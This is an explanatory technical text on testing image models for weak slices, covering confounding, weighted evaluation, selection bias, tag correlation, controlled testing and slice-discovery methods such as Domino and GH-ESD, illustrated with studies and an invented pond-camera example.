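An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), considered whether time of day might explain a gap between groups of people. It tested how well detectors find pedestrians with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K's driving images. It included only pedestrians who appeared fairly large in the images, because their skin tone was easier to judge, which left 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. When boxes had to overlap the true box by at least 75%, eight detectors scored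 an average precision of 67.1 out of 100 for lighter skin and 55.9 for darker skin.

Wilson and colleagues trained one detector ten times on BDD100K. Overall, it scored 59.8 on people with lighter skin and 53.5 on people with darker skin. If people with darker skin appeared more often at night, poor lighting might have caused this gap. To check, they split the detector's results by time of day.

| | Lighter skin: people | Lighter skin: score | Darker skin: people | Darker skin: score |
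|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 297 | 63.9 | 75 | 58.4 |
| Night | 69 | 41.7 | 15 | 53.2 |

The daytime gap is 5.5 points, close to the overall gap of 6.3, but at night the detector did better on people with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that time of day caused the overall gap. The counts of people support this finding better than the scores do, because the two groups have almost the same mix of day and night. Night images contain 19% of the lighter-skinned people and 17% of the darker-skinned people.

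The reversal at night is much less certain, because it depends on 15 people with darker skin. Training the detector ten times doesn't help, since all ten copies were tested on the same 15 people. (The study's text gives the number of pedestrians at night as 144, but its table adds up to 84.) Wilson and colleagues were also cautious about the overall gap, estimating that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians.

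They also ruled out partly hidden pedestrians as the explanation. When they removed these pedestrians from the test, the average gap for the eight detectors grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. They then looked at the training data, where lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by more than three to one. Weighting mistakes on darker-skinned people up to ten times as heavily improved the scores for both groups, but the gap only shrank from 6.3 points to between 5.1 and 5.8.

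When boxes had to overlap by only 50%, the eight detectors scored 92.0 for lighter skin and 91.4 for darker skin. They found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. The human annotators' boxes may instead have been less accurate for this group, perhaps because of lower contrast with the background.

Biased labels can produce a gap like this. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that trace the outlines of objects, after deliberately shrinking some of the outlines in the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model showed a gap of 0.120 between two groups when measured against the altered outlines, but 0.006 when measured against the correct ones. Before attributing a gap to darkness, a tester should therefore have someone check a sample of the labels in both slices.

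### Can the best possible model have a slice gap?

Even the best possible model may score differently on two slices. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied this for groups of people in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Their best possible model gives the true probability of each answer, given the information available to it.

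Suppose mist makes ducks and logs look like the same dark shape in some of the pond images. If 70% of these misty images show ducks and the rest show logs, no model can be right on more than 70% of them. If the best model is right on 99% of clear images, and these misty images make up 5% of the total at one pond and 30% at another, it will score 97.6% at the first pond and 90.3% at the second. More training won't close this gap, though a better sensor might.

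Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several ways two groups' data can differ. The table illustrates them with two invented ponds.

| Name | What differs | Example | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of picture is | One pond has more mist, but a given picture is equally likely to show a duck at both | The mix of pictures |
| Outcome shift | What the same picture means | The same dark shape is usually a duck at one pond and usually a log at the other | Neither the pictures nor the answers alone |
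| Label shift | How common the target is | One pond has more ducks, but they look the same | The mix of answers |
| Presentation shift | How the target or other objects look | The ducks at one pond have duller feathers | Neither the pictures nor the answers alone |

Real data can combine several of these. In every case, the best model's average performance can differ between groups. Its recall and false-alarm rate are guaranteed to be equal across groups only under label shift, and only if the model isn't told which group an image belongs to. So unequal recall at two ponds doesn't show that a better model is possible.

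The remedy that Pfohl and colleagues propose is weighted evaluation, which is closely related to standardisation. For the retrained camera, it would work like this:

1. Choose what to hold constant, here whether a decoy is in view.
2. Give every image in the test set a weight equal to the chance that an image with its decoy tag comes from the night slice. This is 200/1,100 = 0.18 for images without a decoy and 800/900 = 0.89 for images with one.
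3. Calculate the weighted accuracy over all 2,000 images. It is 90.1%, which is how the camera does on the whole collection when 80% of the images show a decoy.
4. Subtract this from the night slice's own accuracy of 89.6%.

Before weighting, night accuracy is 3.8 points below the overall accuracy of 93.4%. After weighting, it is 0.5 points below, so decoys explain most of the difference. If the weighted difference were zero, allowing for chance, decoys could explain all of it.

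The 0.5 points are less than the 2-point drop that darkness really causes, because the weighted average also includes the night images and gives them most of the weight. The method is therefore better for testing whether a difference remains than for measuring the effect of darkness. Its advantage is that no weight can be larger than 1. Other ways of weighting divide by these chances, so a few images from a rare combination can dominate the result.

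Weighting doesn't show whether the model performs well. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a very poor model can pass the same test as the best possible one. If the camera mistook every decoy for a duck, holding decoys constant could remove the gap between day and night without correcting any of those mistakes.

Pfohl and colleagues, who didn't use images, checked their predictions in simulations and then applied the weighting to Californian census records. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

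The same arithmetic works for conditions such as terrain or weather, but one assumption needs to change. Pfohl and colleagues assume that belonging to a group doesn't directly change a person's data or outcome, and that differences between groups come from other factors that vary between them. Darkness does directly change a picture, so if ducks are harder to recognise at night because they look darker, a tester should count that as the effect of darkness, not correct for it.

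For the same reason, the tester shouldn't try to hold the whole picture constant. Day and night pictures hardly overlap, so almost all the weight would go to the night images. The tester would then be comparing the night slice with itself, and the difference would be close to zero whatever its cause. It makes more sense to control for recorded conditions that darkness doesn't cause, such as terrain and decoys.

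### When the collection leaves images out

Biased selection of images can invalidate both the raw comparison and the weighted one. Suppose the pond camera takes 200 night images of ducks, 100 clear and 100 dim. It detects the duck in 95 of the clear images and 45 of the dim ones, so its recall is 70%. But the person who labels the images can't make out the duck in 80 of the dim ones and discards them. If the camera detects the duck in 9 of the 20 that remain, its measured recall is 104 out of 120, or 87%. If hardly any daytime images are discarded, the measured gap between day and night will leave out most of the harm that darkness does to recall.

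Pfohl and colleagues worked out when a model trained on selected data remains reliable for everyone. If selection depends only on the group, or only on the information the model uses, the best model for each group still gives correct probabilities. If it depends only on the answer, the probabilities become wrong, but a given score still means the same thing in every group. If it depends on the answer together with the group or the other information, a given score may mean different things in different groups. Estimating the size of the error from the selected data requires some knowledge of how the selection happened. Testers should therefore record which images were discarded and why, and keep unclear images in a separate slice.

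Wilson and colleagues had a similar problem with their training images. Annotators agreed on the skin type of only 3,513 of 4,979 pedestrians. If agreement fell more in poor light for one skin tone than for the other, a comparison based on those 3,513 people would be misleading.

### Finding linked tags

A tester can look for confounding before testing any model, by counting how often each value of one tag occurs with each value of another. With many tags, it helps to summarise each pair in one number. Mutual information measures how much knowing one tag reduces uncertainty about another:

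*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

The sum covers every pair of values. If the tags are independent, *P*(*a*, *b*) equals *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*) for every pair, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

DataEval, a software package for checking datasets, has a balance measure that shows how strongly two tags are related. According to DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, it is the mutual information of the two tags divided by the smaller of their entropies, where entropy is the uncertainty about a tag when nothing else is known. A score of 0 means the tags are independent, and a score of 1 means knowing one tag is enough to work out the other.

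In the retrained camera's test set, the entropy is 1 bit for time of day and 0.99 bits for decoys. Knowing the time of day leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about decoys, so the mutual information is 0.40 bits and the score is also 0.40. By default, DataEval flags two tags as highly correlated only if their score is above 0.5. It wouldn't flag this pair, although the link between darkness and decoys causes almost three-quarters of the raw gap. The harm a link does also depends on how strongly each condition affects the model, which can't be calculated from the tags.

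High scores can also be harmless. In an example from the software's documentation, the image ID scores 1.0 with both weather and camera angle because each ID belongs to one image and so determines all its tags. The measure also isn't adjusted for chance, so scores may be too high in small datasets or for tags with many values.

Checking tags two at a time can miss a relationship among three. Suppose decoys appear in all the night images of the marsh, all the day images of the meadow, and no others, and each terrain accounts for half the images at each time. Each pair of tags then shows zero association, but a tester who compares day with night in the marsh is also comparing images without decoys to images with them. A table of all the combinations of the three tags would show this.

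The balance measure also compares tags with the correct answer, which matters most for training data. In an example from DataEval's *Metadata*, all the cow pictures come from Washington state and all the horse pictures come from Arizona, so a model could learn to tell them apart by the scenery instead of the animal.

The linked tag can be something a person wouldn't notice. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) trained models on images whose compression settings were correlated with their labels. The stronger the correlation, the more sensitive the models became to how an image was taken or processed. If the day and night images at the pond come from different cameras or were compressed differently, the tester should record that too.

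### Changing one condition at a time

The most convincing way to isolate a cause is to change one condition and keep everything else the same. A tester can do this with matched pairs, photographing the same scene twice, for example with the same wooden decoy in the same place by day and at night. Suppose the model is right on both images in 170 of 200 pairs, wrong on both in 6, right only by day in 20 and right only at night in 4. Its accuracy is 95% by day and 87% at night. If darkness made no difference and the pairs were independent, the 24 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen less than 0.2% of the time.

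Matching is harder with live ducks because they move between the day and night photographs. The tester can instead pair each night image with an existing day image that has the same terrain, decoy tag and distance to the duck. This leaves out images without a match, so the result may not apply to the most unusual scenes. Like standardisation, pairing also doesn't account for differences that nobody recorded.

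Random assignment can break links with unrecorded conditions too. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a test set of photographs with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. In ordinary photographs, chairs usually stand upright in rooms. When rotation and background are both random, a performance gap between upright and overturned chairs can't be due to the background, except by chance.

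Barbu and colleagues found that models did 40% to 45% worse on these photographs than on other benchmarks. This comparison is less well controlled than the photographs themselves, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objected that the models had been given whole, cluttered scenes with several objects, so the drop reflects the difficulty of both picking out an object and recognising it. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) noted that the models' training images were less cluttered, but still considered the collection a very good test for realistic situations.

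Controlled photography also limits what can be tested. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the objects in this collection are indoor things that people can move and that aren't too large, small, fragile or dangerous. That excludes ships, storms and wild ducks. But a pond owner can toss one coin each evening to decide whether to put out a decoy and another to decide whether to switch on a floodlight. Over enough nights, neither will be linked to the weather or the number of ducks. The floodlight would also separate the effect of darkness from that of other things that change at night, unless it frightens the ducks away.

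Simulation gives the most control. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) used computer models of objects, turning each one in many directions against a plain grey background. Another set of images kept the object still and rotated only the background, in steps of 2 degrees. If an image model's answer changes across that second set, the object's pose can't be the reason.

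A controlled experiment can still be misread. *Objaverse* (2022) rendered each object from 12 random directions on a plain background. Models recognised objects from at least one of the 12 directions much more often than from a single random direction, and the paper concluded that models do much worse on unusual views. Since only the direction changed, the gap does show that direction affects the answers, but it doesn't show that unusual directions are harder. A model that was right on a random 30% of views would recognise almost 99% of objects at least once in 12 tries, even if no direction was harder than another. Testing the claim about unusual views would require scoring usual and unusual directions separately.

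Plain backgrounds also leave out any effect that occurs only when a condition is combined with another. For the original pond camera, a simulation that varied only the light over empty water would have shown the 8-point loss in the dark but not the 50-point loss with a decoy in view.

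## How are failures found that no tag describes?

Testers can compare or vary only the conditions they have thought of. Suppose the hypothetical pond camera misses ducks when water drops are on its lens, and no tag records the drops. These misses will be spread across several slices for light, terrain and decoys, and may not stand out in any of them.

### Labels, reviews and clusters

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named three ways to look for such failures and tried all of them on X-rays.

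In schema completion, an expert lists the kinds of case that matter before the test, and the test images are labelled accordingly. This method showed that the hip-fracture model was weaker on cervical and subtle fractures. A professional body could agree on a standard list so that every developer reports the same slices. But labelling is slow, new treatments can make a list out of date, and a list doesn't help find failures on kinds of case that the expert left out.

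In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, then labels only the images needed to check it. A radiologist discovered the problem with chest drains this way. Auditing takes less work, and the expert doesn't have to predict the problem. However, it depends on what the expert notices, and a rare kind of case may produce too few mistakes to show a pattern.

In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar images and compares the groups' error rates. A person then looks at the groups with high error rates to work out what their images have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used *k*-means, which places *k* centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. They measured distance in the model's internal features, the numbers from which the network computes its final answer.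 They tried two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they found the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

| Kind of case | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with a chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Abnormal limb with metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
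| Abnormal limb with joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

Clustering separated the chest X-rays with drains from those without. But the researchers already knew about the drains, so this doesn't show that someone who didn't know would have noticed that the drains were missing. On the limb X-rays, the two clusters had almost the same contents, although the model was much better on hardware than on joint disease. Joint disease was far rarer in both clusters than overall, so most joint disease cases were probably in clusters that the procedure didn't select.

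### Searching combinations of existing tags

If the images already have tags, a program can search combinations of tags for weak slices, as Slice Finder and a later tool, SliceLine, do. It can skip many combinations because adding a tag to a slice can only remove images from it. Suppose a tester wants slices with at least 100 images and an error rate of at least 30%. Such a slice must contain at least 30 errors. If the pond camera made only 20 errors in windy weather, the program can discard "windy" and every combination that includes it. The camera made 150 errors at night and 160 with a decoy in view, so the program checks the combination of those two tags and finds 60 errors in 100 images.

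SliceLine uses limits of this kind on both size and error. Slice Finder starts with single tags and stops dividing a slice once that slice counts as weak. This keeps the list short, but Slice Finder might report "night" and "decoy present" and never check the combination, where the camera does far worse.

This kind of search can't identify a cause that nobody recorded. If most of the images with drops on the lens happen to come from the marsh at dusk, the program may report "marsh at dusk", and the owner may install a lamp even though the camera needs a lens hood.

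*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts missing tags, such as age group or image quality, from medical images. It corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with real tags, and keeps those probabilities instead of assigning each image to one slice. The predicted tags can replace missing records, but only for conditions that somebody has already listed.

HiBug2, another tool, has a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) describe each object, then searches combinations of the descriptions. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on detectors, and it returned 3,666 slices, too many for a person to review. Of these, 2,770 combined three attributes. Combinations of tags can also lose how objects are related. For example, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't show whether the person or the bicycle is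 in front.

### Domino: clustering images with the model's answers

Slice discovery looks for weak groups without using tags. Eyuboglu and colleagues developed a method called Domino and tried it on the car classifier described earlier. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier made 155 errors on the 50,000 photographs. Looking through them revealed several cars with the wrong label, but other patterns were hard to see. Domino works in three steps:

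1. Embed the images. CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. CLIP has learned to give similar features to images and phrases with similar meanings.
2. Fit the clusters. Each cluster has its own typical features, correct labels and predictions, and Domino looks for clusters in which all three are consistent.
3. Describe each cluster. Domino fills in templates such as "a photo of [blank]", converts the phrases into features with CLIP, and lists the phrases that best match the cluster.

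For an image with features *z*, correct label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, the fit to cluster *j* is

fit = (share of images in *j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

The program alternates between assigning images to clusters with this formula and recalculating each cluster from its images. The number γ controls how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose the pond camera misses a duck among reeds, and two clusters of equal size match the image's features equally well. In both clusters, 90% of the images show a duck, but the camera reports one in 90% of cluster A's images and 10% of cluster B's. If γ is 0, the image is equally likely to belong to either cluster. If γ is 1, the probabilities are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for B, so the image has a 90% chance of belonging to B, where the camera misses most of the ducks. For the car images,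 Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 40, presumably because the 128 numbers that describe each image would otherwise outweigh the labels and predictions.

Domino found slices of car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. The slice of interiors had 15 images, mostly of cars that the classifier had missed. The images in another slice seemed to have nothing in common.

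These examples don't show how many weak slices Domino missed. To measure that, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained thousands of models with deliberate weaknesses, including the necktie classifier that failed on people wearing eyeglasses. Domino found that weakness, and the ten images that best fitted its slice all showed someone with eyeglasses and no necktie, a precision-at-10 of 100%. Across all the tests, methods that used features learned from images and text together did at least 9 percentage points better than those using features from one kind of data, and 15 points better than those using the tested model's own features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the model's own features, which may partly explain their poor result on limb X-rays.

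Domino did best of the methods compared, but it still missed more than 60% of the coherent weak slices, so a Domino search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden failures.

### GH-ESD: testing failures described in words

Zhang and colleagues at Apple reversed the order of Domino's steps. Their method, GH-ESD, first generates descriptions of possible failures, then checks whether the model makes more errors on objects that match them. It works on individual objects, so it can find detector failures that depend on what is next to an object.

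Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, lists hypotheses about likely failures from a short description of the task. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, describes objects in a sample of the images, and Gemini turns recurring features into more hypotheses. Qwen2.5-VL then answers yes or no to whether each object matches each hypothesis, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". If *a* and *b* are its raw scores for "yes" and "no", the strength of the match is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), a number between 0 and 1.

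If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as objects match it more closely. GH-ESD keeps the objects with a match above 0.5, ranks them, and fits lines relating match to error in many small groups of neighbours. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. For example, it accepted dumpsters that look like trucks but rejected very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend. Picking the steepest of many lines makes chance findings more likely, especially when a group can have as few as five objects. But Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a statistically significant rank correlation, which performed about equally well and remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

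To compare methods, a research team ran four detectors on more than 12,000 images, and three researchers used the errors to define 21 kinds of failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to another 21 kinds for models that trace outlines. On the detector failures, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. When only the top five objects counted, its lead shrank to 0.78 against 0.77 for HiBug2 using Gemini. The test was easier than real use because the researchers replaced all errors outside the defined slices with correct answers, so no other mistakes could mislead the search.

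GH-ESD's list was much shorter, with 102 slices. Of these, 74% were related to a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's slices. However, the model that judged which slices were related, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

Most of GH-ESD's success came from failures that the language model could predict before it had any information about the images. Used alone, the hypotheses it made at that stage scored 0.62, while those based on the images scored 0.21. An expert might have listed many of these predictable failures in advance. GH-ESD may therefore be better at automatically completing a tag schema than at finding failures that nobody would expect.

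### CB-SLICE: tracing failures to concepts

A description from CLIP may match a slice without explaining why the model fails on it. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts such as "medium size" or "lake" and then calculates its answer from those predictions alone. A tester can change one predicted concept and measure how the answer changes.

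CB-SLICE uses only images the model got wrong. It selects the concepts that most affect the model's answers on them, then clusters the images by the model's scores for those concepts. It favours clusters whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. Finally, it describes each cluster by the concepts whose change would most affect whether an image belongs to it.

The table gives precision-at-10 for one version of the model, with its two stages trained together. Each dataset has two known weak slices. MetaShift contains photos of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The task in MNIST-Sum is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits.

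| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 |

CB-SLICE had a large advantage in these tests because its concepts included the attributes that defined the weak slices, such as the background in Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels that can also describe the failures. Like a search over tags, it therefore can't name a cause that nobody listed. It also explains the failures of a concept bottleneck model, so testers who use another kind of model would have to check that their model fails in the same way.

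CB-SLICE can still explain a failure in more detail than the known slices do. The model classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly, so a water background alone didn't cause its mistakes. In one slice, it wrongly predicted "medium size" for landbirds over a lake. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so this error would push the model toward answering "waterbird". In other slices, the model predicted every important concept correctly but still gave the wrong answer, usually because it had seen few training images with that combination of concepts.

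Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. Konforti and colleagues measured a precision-at-10 between 0.53 and 0.72 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Zhang and colleagues reported 1.00. The data may explain part of the difference, since Konforti and colleagues searched images in which most birds appeared against their usual backgrounds, leaving few examples of the weak slices.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

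In the most detailed recent medical test, Bissoto and colleagues trained an enlarged-heart classifier on 178,684 chest X-rays, then used a simplified version of Domino to divide other X-rays into 15 groups. They fitted the groups on 22,263 validation images and measured performance on 22,281 test images. They grouped the images by CLIP features and the classifier's predictions, without using the correct labels, so that a hospital could assign new patients to groups before knowing their diagnoses.

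The discovered groups contained between 223 and 4,354 test images. Their accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, though the abstract gives 0.90 as the maximum. Accuracy in 17 groups defined by single tags, such as sex, age or angle of view, ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, though the published table lists one at 0.95. Recall ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 in the discovered groups and from 0.39 to 0.60 in the tagged ones. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that slice discovery exposes larger gaps than tags do.

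They described each group by the tags that were clearly more common inside it than outside. The table shows eight of the 15.

| Group | Description | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 98% |
| A10 | Positive predictions, X-ray taken from behind, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 76% | 77% | 24% |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 77% | 59% | 17% |
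| A6 | Unknown | 88% | 22% | 4% |
| A0 | Men, high body-mass index | 89% | 10% | 5% |
| A4 | Support devices, unknown | 89% | 39% | 4% |
| A14 | Support devices, unknown | 91% | 15% | 2% |
| A7 | X-ray taken from behind, unknown | 92% | 44% | 4% |

Differences in prevalence explain part of the range in accuracy, as they did for the gap between younger and older patients. The share of patients with an enlarged heart ran from 8% to 61% in the discovered groups, but only from 10% to 24% in the tagged ones. Bissoto and colleagues argue that prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because recall and the area under the curve, which don't depend on prevalence, also varied.

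However, both scores depend on how the groups were made. Suppose the pond camera reports a duck in 80 of 100 images with a duck and 10 of 100 without one. If a tester groups the images by what the camera reported, recall and the false-alarm rate are both 100% in the "duck" group and 0% in the "no duck" group. The gap is as large as possible, but the tester hasn't learned which ducks are hard to see.

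A5, the worst group, is close to this extreme. It consists almost entirely of X-rays that the classifier predicted were positive, so its accuracy is roughly the share of those predictions that were correct. The classifier's overall recall of 47%, false-alarm rate of 6% and accuracy of 87% imply that about 58% of all its positive predictions were correct, so A5's accuracy of 61% is no worse than usual. The low area under the curve in A5 (0.67) is also unsurprising, because selecting images with high scores leaves out the easy comparisons between clearly enlarged and clearly normal hearts.

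Without A5, accuracy in the discovered groups runs from 0.76 to 0.92, a range hardly wider than that of the tagged groups. Only A5 had a statistically significant difference in the area under the curve. The tagged groups were also mostly larger, and each was defined by a single tag, so combinations of tags might have revealed bigger gaps.

Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Some unexplained differences may come from a condition that nobody recorded. For example, A4 and A14 have similar descriptions, but their recall differs by 24 points. The margin of error for A4 is 18 points either way, though, so the difference could be much smaller.

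Even a clear description can be misleading. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could check patients with the characteristics of A0 by hand, because recall for that group was only 10%. Yet recall was 48% for all men and 47% for all patients with a body-mass index over 40. When the researchers repeated the search with CLIP-like features learned from medical images, one group described as "older patients" had a recall of 17%, but recall for everyone over 60 was 45%. The description therefore overstated the risk for most older patients. A hospital should measure recall on everyone who fits a description before using it as a warning.

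Bissoto and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness in A10, where they had noticed many pacemakers. They retrained the classifier to lower its error rate on either A10 or the other images, whichever was higher. Balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had the pacemaker label, so a few images could account for the gain. The original classifier's balanced accuracy on the whole test set was also 70.0%, so X-rays with pacemakers weren't a weak slice by that measure.

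In a controlled test, Bissoto and colleagues added a bright line and a hospital tag to X-rays so that both marks became misleading cues. The method separated all four combinations of the marks and revealed performance gaps that a tester who knew about only one mark would have missed. This supports using the method to find strong visual cues, though the researchers had made these cues strong on purpose.

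### Do discovered slices lead people to the right conclusions?

To act on a slice, someone usually has to describe it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether 15 computer science students could do this. The students looked at groups of 20 photographs of objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli, many of which a model had failed to recognise, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly in each group. Some groups came from Domino, some came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some consisted of random errors.

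The students wrote 180 hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues looked for other images that matched each description, including ones the model had got right, and found enough to check 136 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general. By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino, a tool for finding such groups, were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot and 35% from random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

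A clear common theme didn't make a hypothesis more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. Students also often disagreed about what the images had in common. The three students who looked at each slice all gave the same description for only 25% of slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

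The reason is probably that slice discovery selects for errors. Suppose the pond camera finds 90% of ducks everywhere, including 900 of 1,000 ducks among reeds. A program looking for similar errors could group 20 of the 100 ducks that the camera missed there. All 20 images would show reeds, so a tester would naturally conclude that reeds cause failures. The tester would need the 900 successful images to see that the camera does as well among reeds as elsewhere.

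This objection has good replies, but they address different parts of it. Bissoto and colleagues measured performance on new images, which prevents chance errors in the original images from making a group look weak. This doesn't solve the problem with A5, because the program also uses the classifier's answers to sort the new images. To avoid that, a tester can form groups without using the predictions, or score all new images that fit a written description, as Johnson and colleagues did. GH-ESD's check also includes objects that the model handled correctly, unlike CB-SLICE's clusters, which contain only mistakes.

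Bissoto and colleagues also argue that a group can be useful without a description. If software assigns a new patient to a group with a known high error rate, it can send the X-ray to a specialist. This avoids the mistakes people make in naming groups. For A5, a doctor would check the positive reports. But without a description, it is harder to know what new images to collect or whether the group will stay the same at another hospital.

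The students' results come from one image collection and two older methods, and people with more experience of a task might write better descriptions. Hypotheses from Domino's slices were right about twice as often as those from random errors, so the results support using slice discovery to generate hypotheses, but not treating its output as a test result.

### The worst group of a given size

Li and colleagues, who compared the satellite models, take another approach. They estimate the worst average performance on any group that makes up at least a given share of the images, without trying to name that group. The tester chooses which information can define the groups, and the method considers every group that this information allows.

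When the error rates are known, the worst group with a share α of the images contains those with the highest expected error rates. In the pond camera's original results, the error rate was 60% at night with a decoy (1% of the images), 10% with only one of these conditions (19%), and 2% by day without a decoy (80%).

| Smallest share allowed | Worst error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% |
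| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 4.1% |

For a 10% share, the group includes every night image with a decoy and enough images with a 10% error rate to make up the rest, so its error rate is (1 × 60% + 9 × 10%)/10 = 15%. In general, if μ(*Z*) is the expected error given the chosen information *Z*,

worst error = the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) × the average of max(μ(*Z*) − η, 0)]

The best η is the error rate at which the group reaches its required size. Here that rate is 10%, and the formula again gives 10% + (1/0.1) × 1% × 50% = 15%.

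A tester can also start with the highest acceptable error rate and calculate the smallest share of the images for which the worst group still meets it. A smaller share means a stronger guarantee, because the guarantee covers smaller groups. If 15% is acceptable, that share is 10% for the pond camera, so every group based on light and decoys that contains at least a tenth of the images has an error rate of 15% or less.

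In practice, the expected error rates can't be observed directly, because the model is either right or wrong on each image. Li and colleagues estimate them by splitting the test images into two parts. On one part, they train a second model to predict errors from the chosen information. They use this second model to pick out the share of the other part with the highest predicted error rate, then correct that prediction using the errors that actually occurred there.

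This method doesn't need a list of slices, but it depends on *Z*. If *Z* contains only light and decoys, the method can't detect a failure caused by drops on the lens, and the guarantee doesn't cover that failure. Li and colleagues allow *Z* to include features of the image itself, so a second network could learn to recognise drops without anyone naming them. But if that network fails to predict the errors, the worst group may look better than it is.

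At the other extreme, *Z* can include both the whole image and its correct answer. If these determine whether the camera is right, a group could contain all of its mistakes. The worst error rate for a 10% share would then rise from 15% to 41%, the same limit that follows from the aggregate error rate alone. For the satellite models, just adding the correct label to the place, date and other metadata made the estimated worst performance much lower.

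A smaller α covers rarer groups, but performance on them is harder to estimate. In Li and colleagues' theory, the error margin grows in proportion to 1/α, so with the same number of images it would be about ten times as wide for a 1% group as for a 10% group. In a study of drug doses, they suggest an α of 5%, because the smallest racial group of patients over 50 makes up about that share of the data.

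## What must a robustness claim say about its slices?

Suppose the maker of the invented pond camera advertises it as "95.9% accurate and robust to night". The figure is correct for the original test set of 10,000 images, but a buyer can't tell from the claim how well the camera works at night, or how dark it has to be to count as night. A buyer could check a claim like the following, in which all details are invented.

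> We tested version 2 of the camera on 10,000 images from one pond. We used none of them to train the camera or to choose its threshold, which was 0.5 throughout. No two images came from the same burst. "Night" means that a light meter beside the camera read below 3 lux. Everything brighter, including dusk, counts as day. A person checked every image for decoys.

| Slice | Images | Accuracy (95% interval) | Ducks found | False alarms |
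|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no decoy | 8,000 | 98% (97.7% to 98.3%) | 3,104 of 3,200 (97%) | 64 of 4,800 (1%) |
| Day, decoy | 1,000 | 90% (88% to 92%) | 380 of 400 (95%) | 80 of 600 (13%) |
| Night, no decoy | 900 | 90% (88% to 92%) | 288 of 360 (80%) | 18 of 540 (3%) |
| Night, decoy | 100 | 40% (31% to 50%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |

> All the night images with a decoy show wooden decoys in the marsh. We have no night images of decoys on other terrain, and no images at all taken in fog, in rain or with water on the lens. Overall accuracy will be 95.9% only where the four situations are as common as in our test (80%, 10%, 9% and 1% of images). We advise against relying on the camera at night where there may be decoys.

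The last two columns matter because the two middle slices have the same accuracy but opposite weaknesses. By day with a decoy, the camera finds nearly all the ducks but gives many false alarms. At night without a decoy, it misses one duck in five but gives few false alarms.

Buyers can also adapt the figures to their own ponds. If a share *d* of the night images has a decoy, night accuracy is 90% minus 50*d* percentage points, so it drops below 80% once more than a fifth of the night images have one. The intervals cover only the chance variation in which images the maker took at this pond, not the differences between this pond and others.

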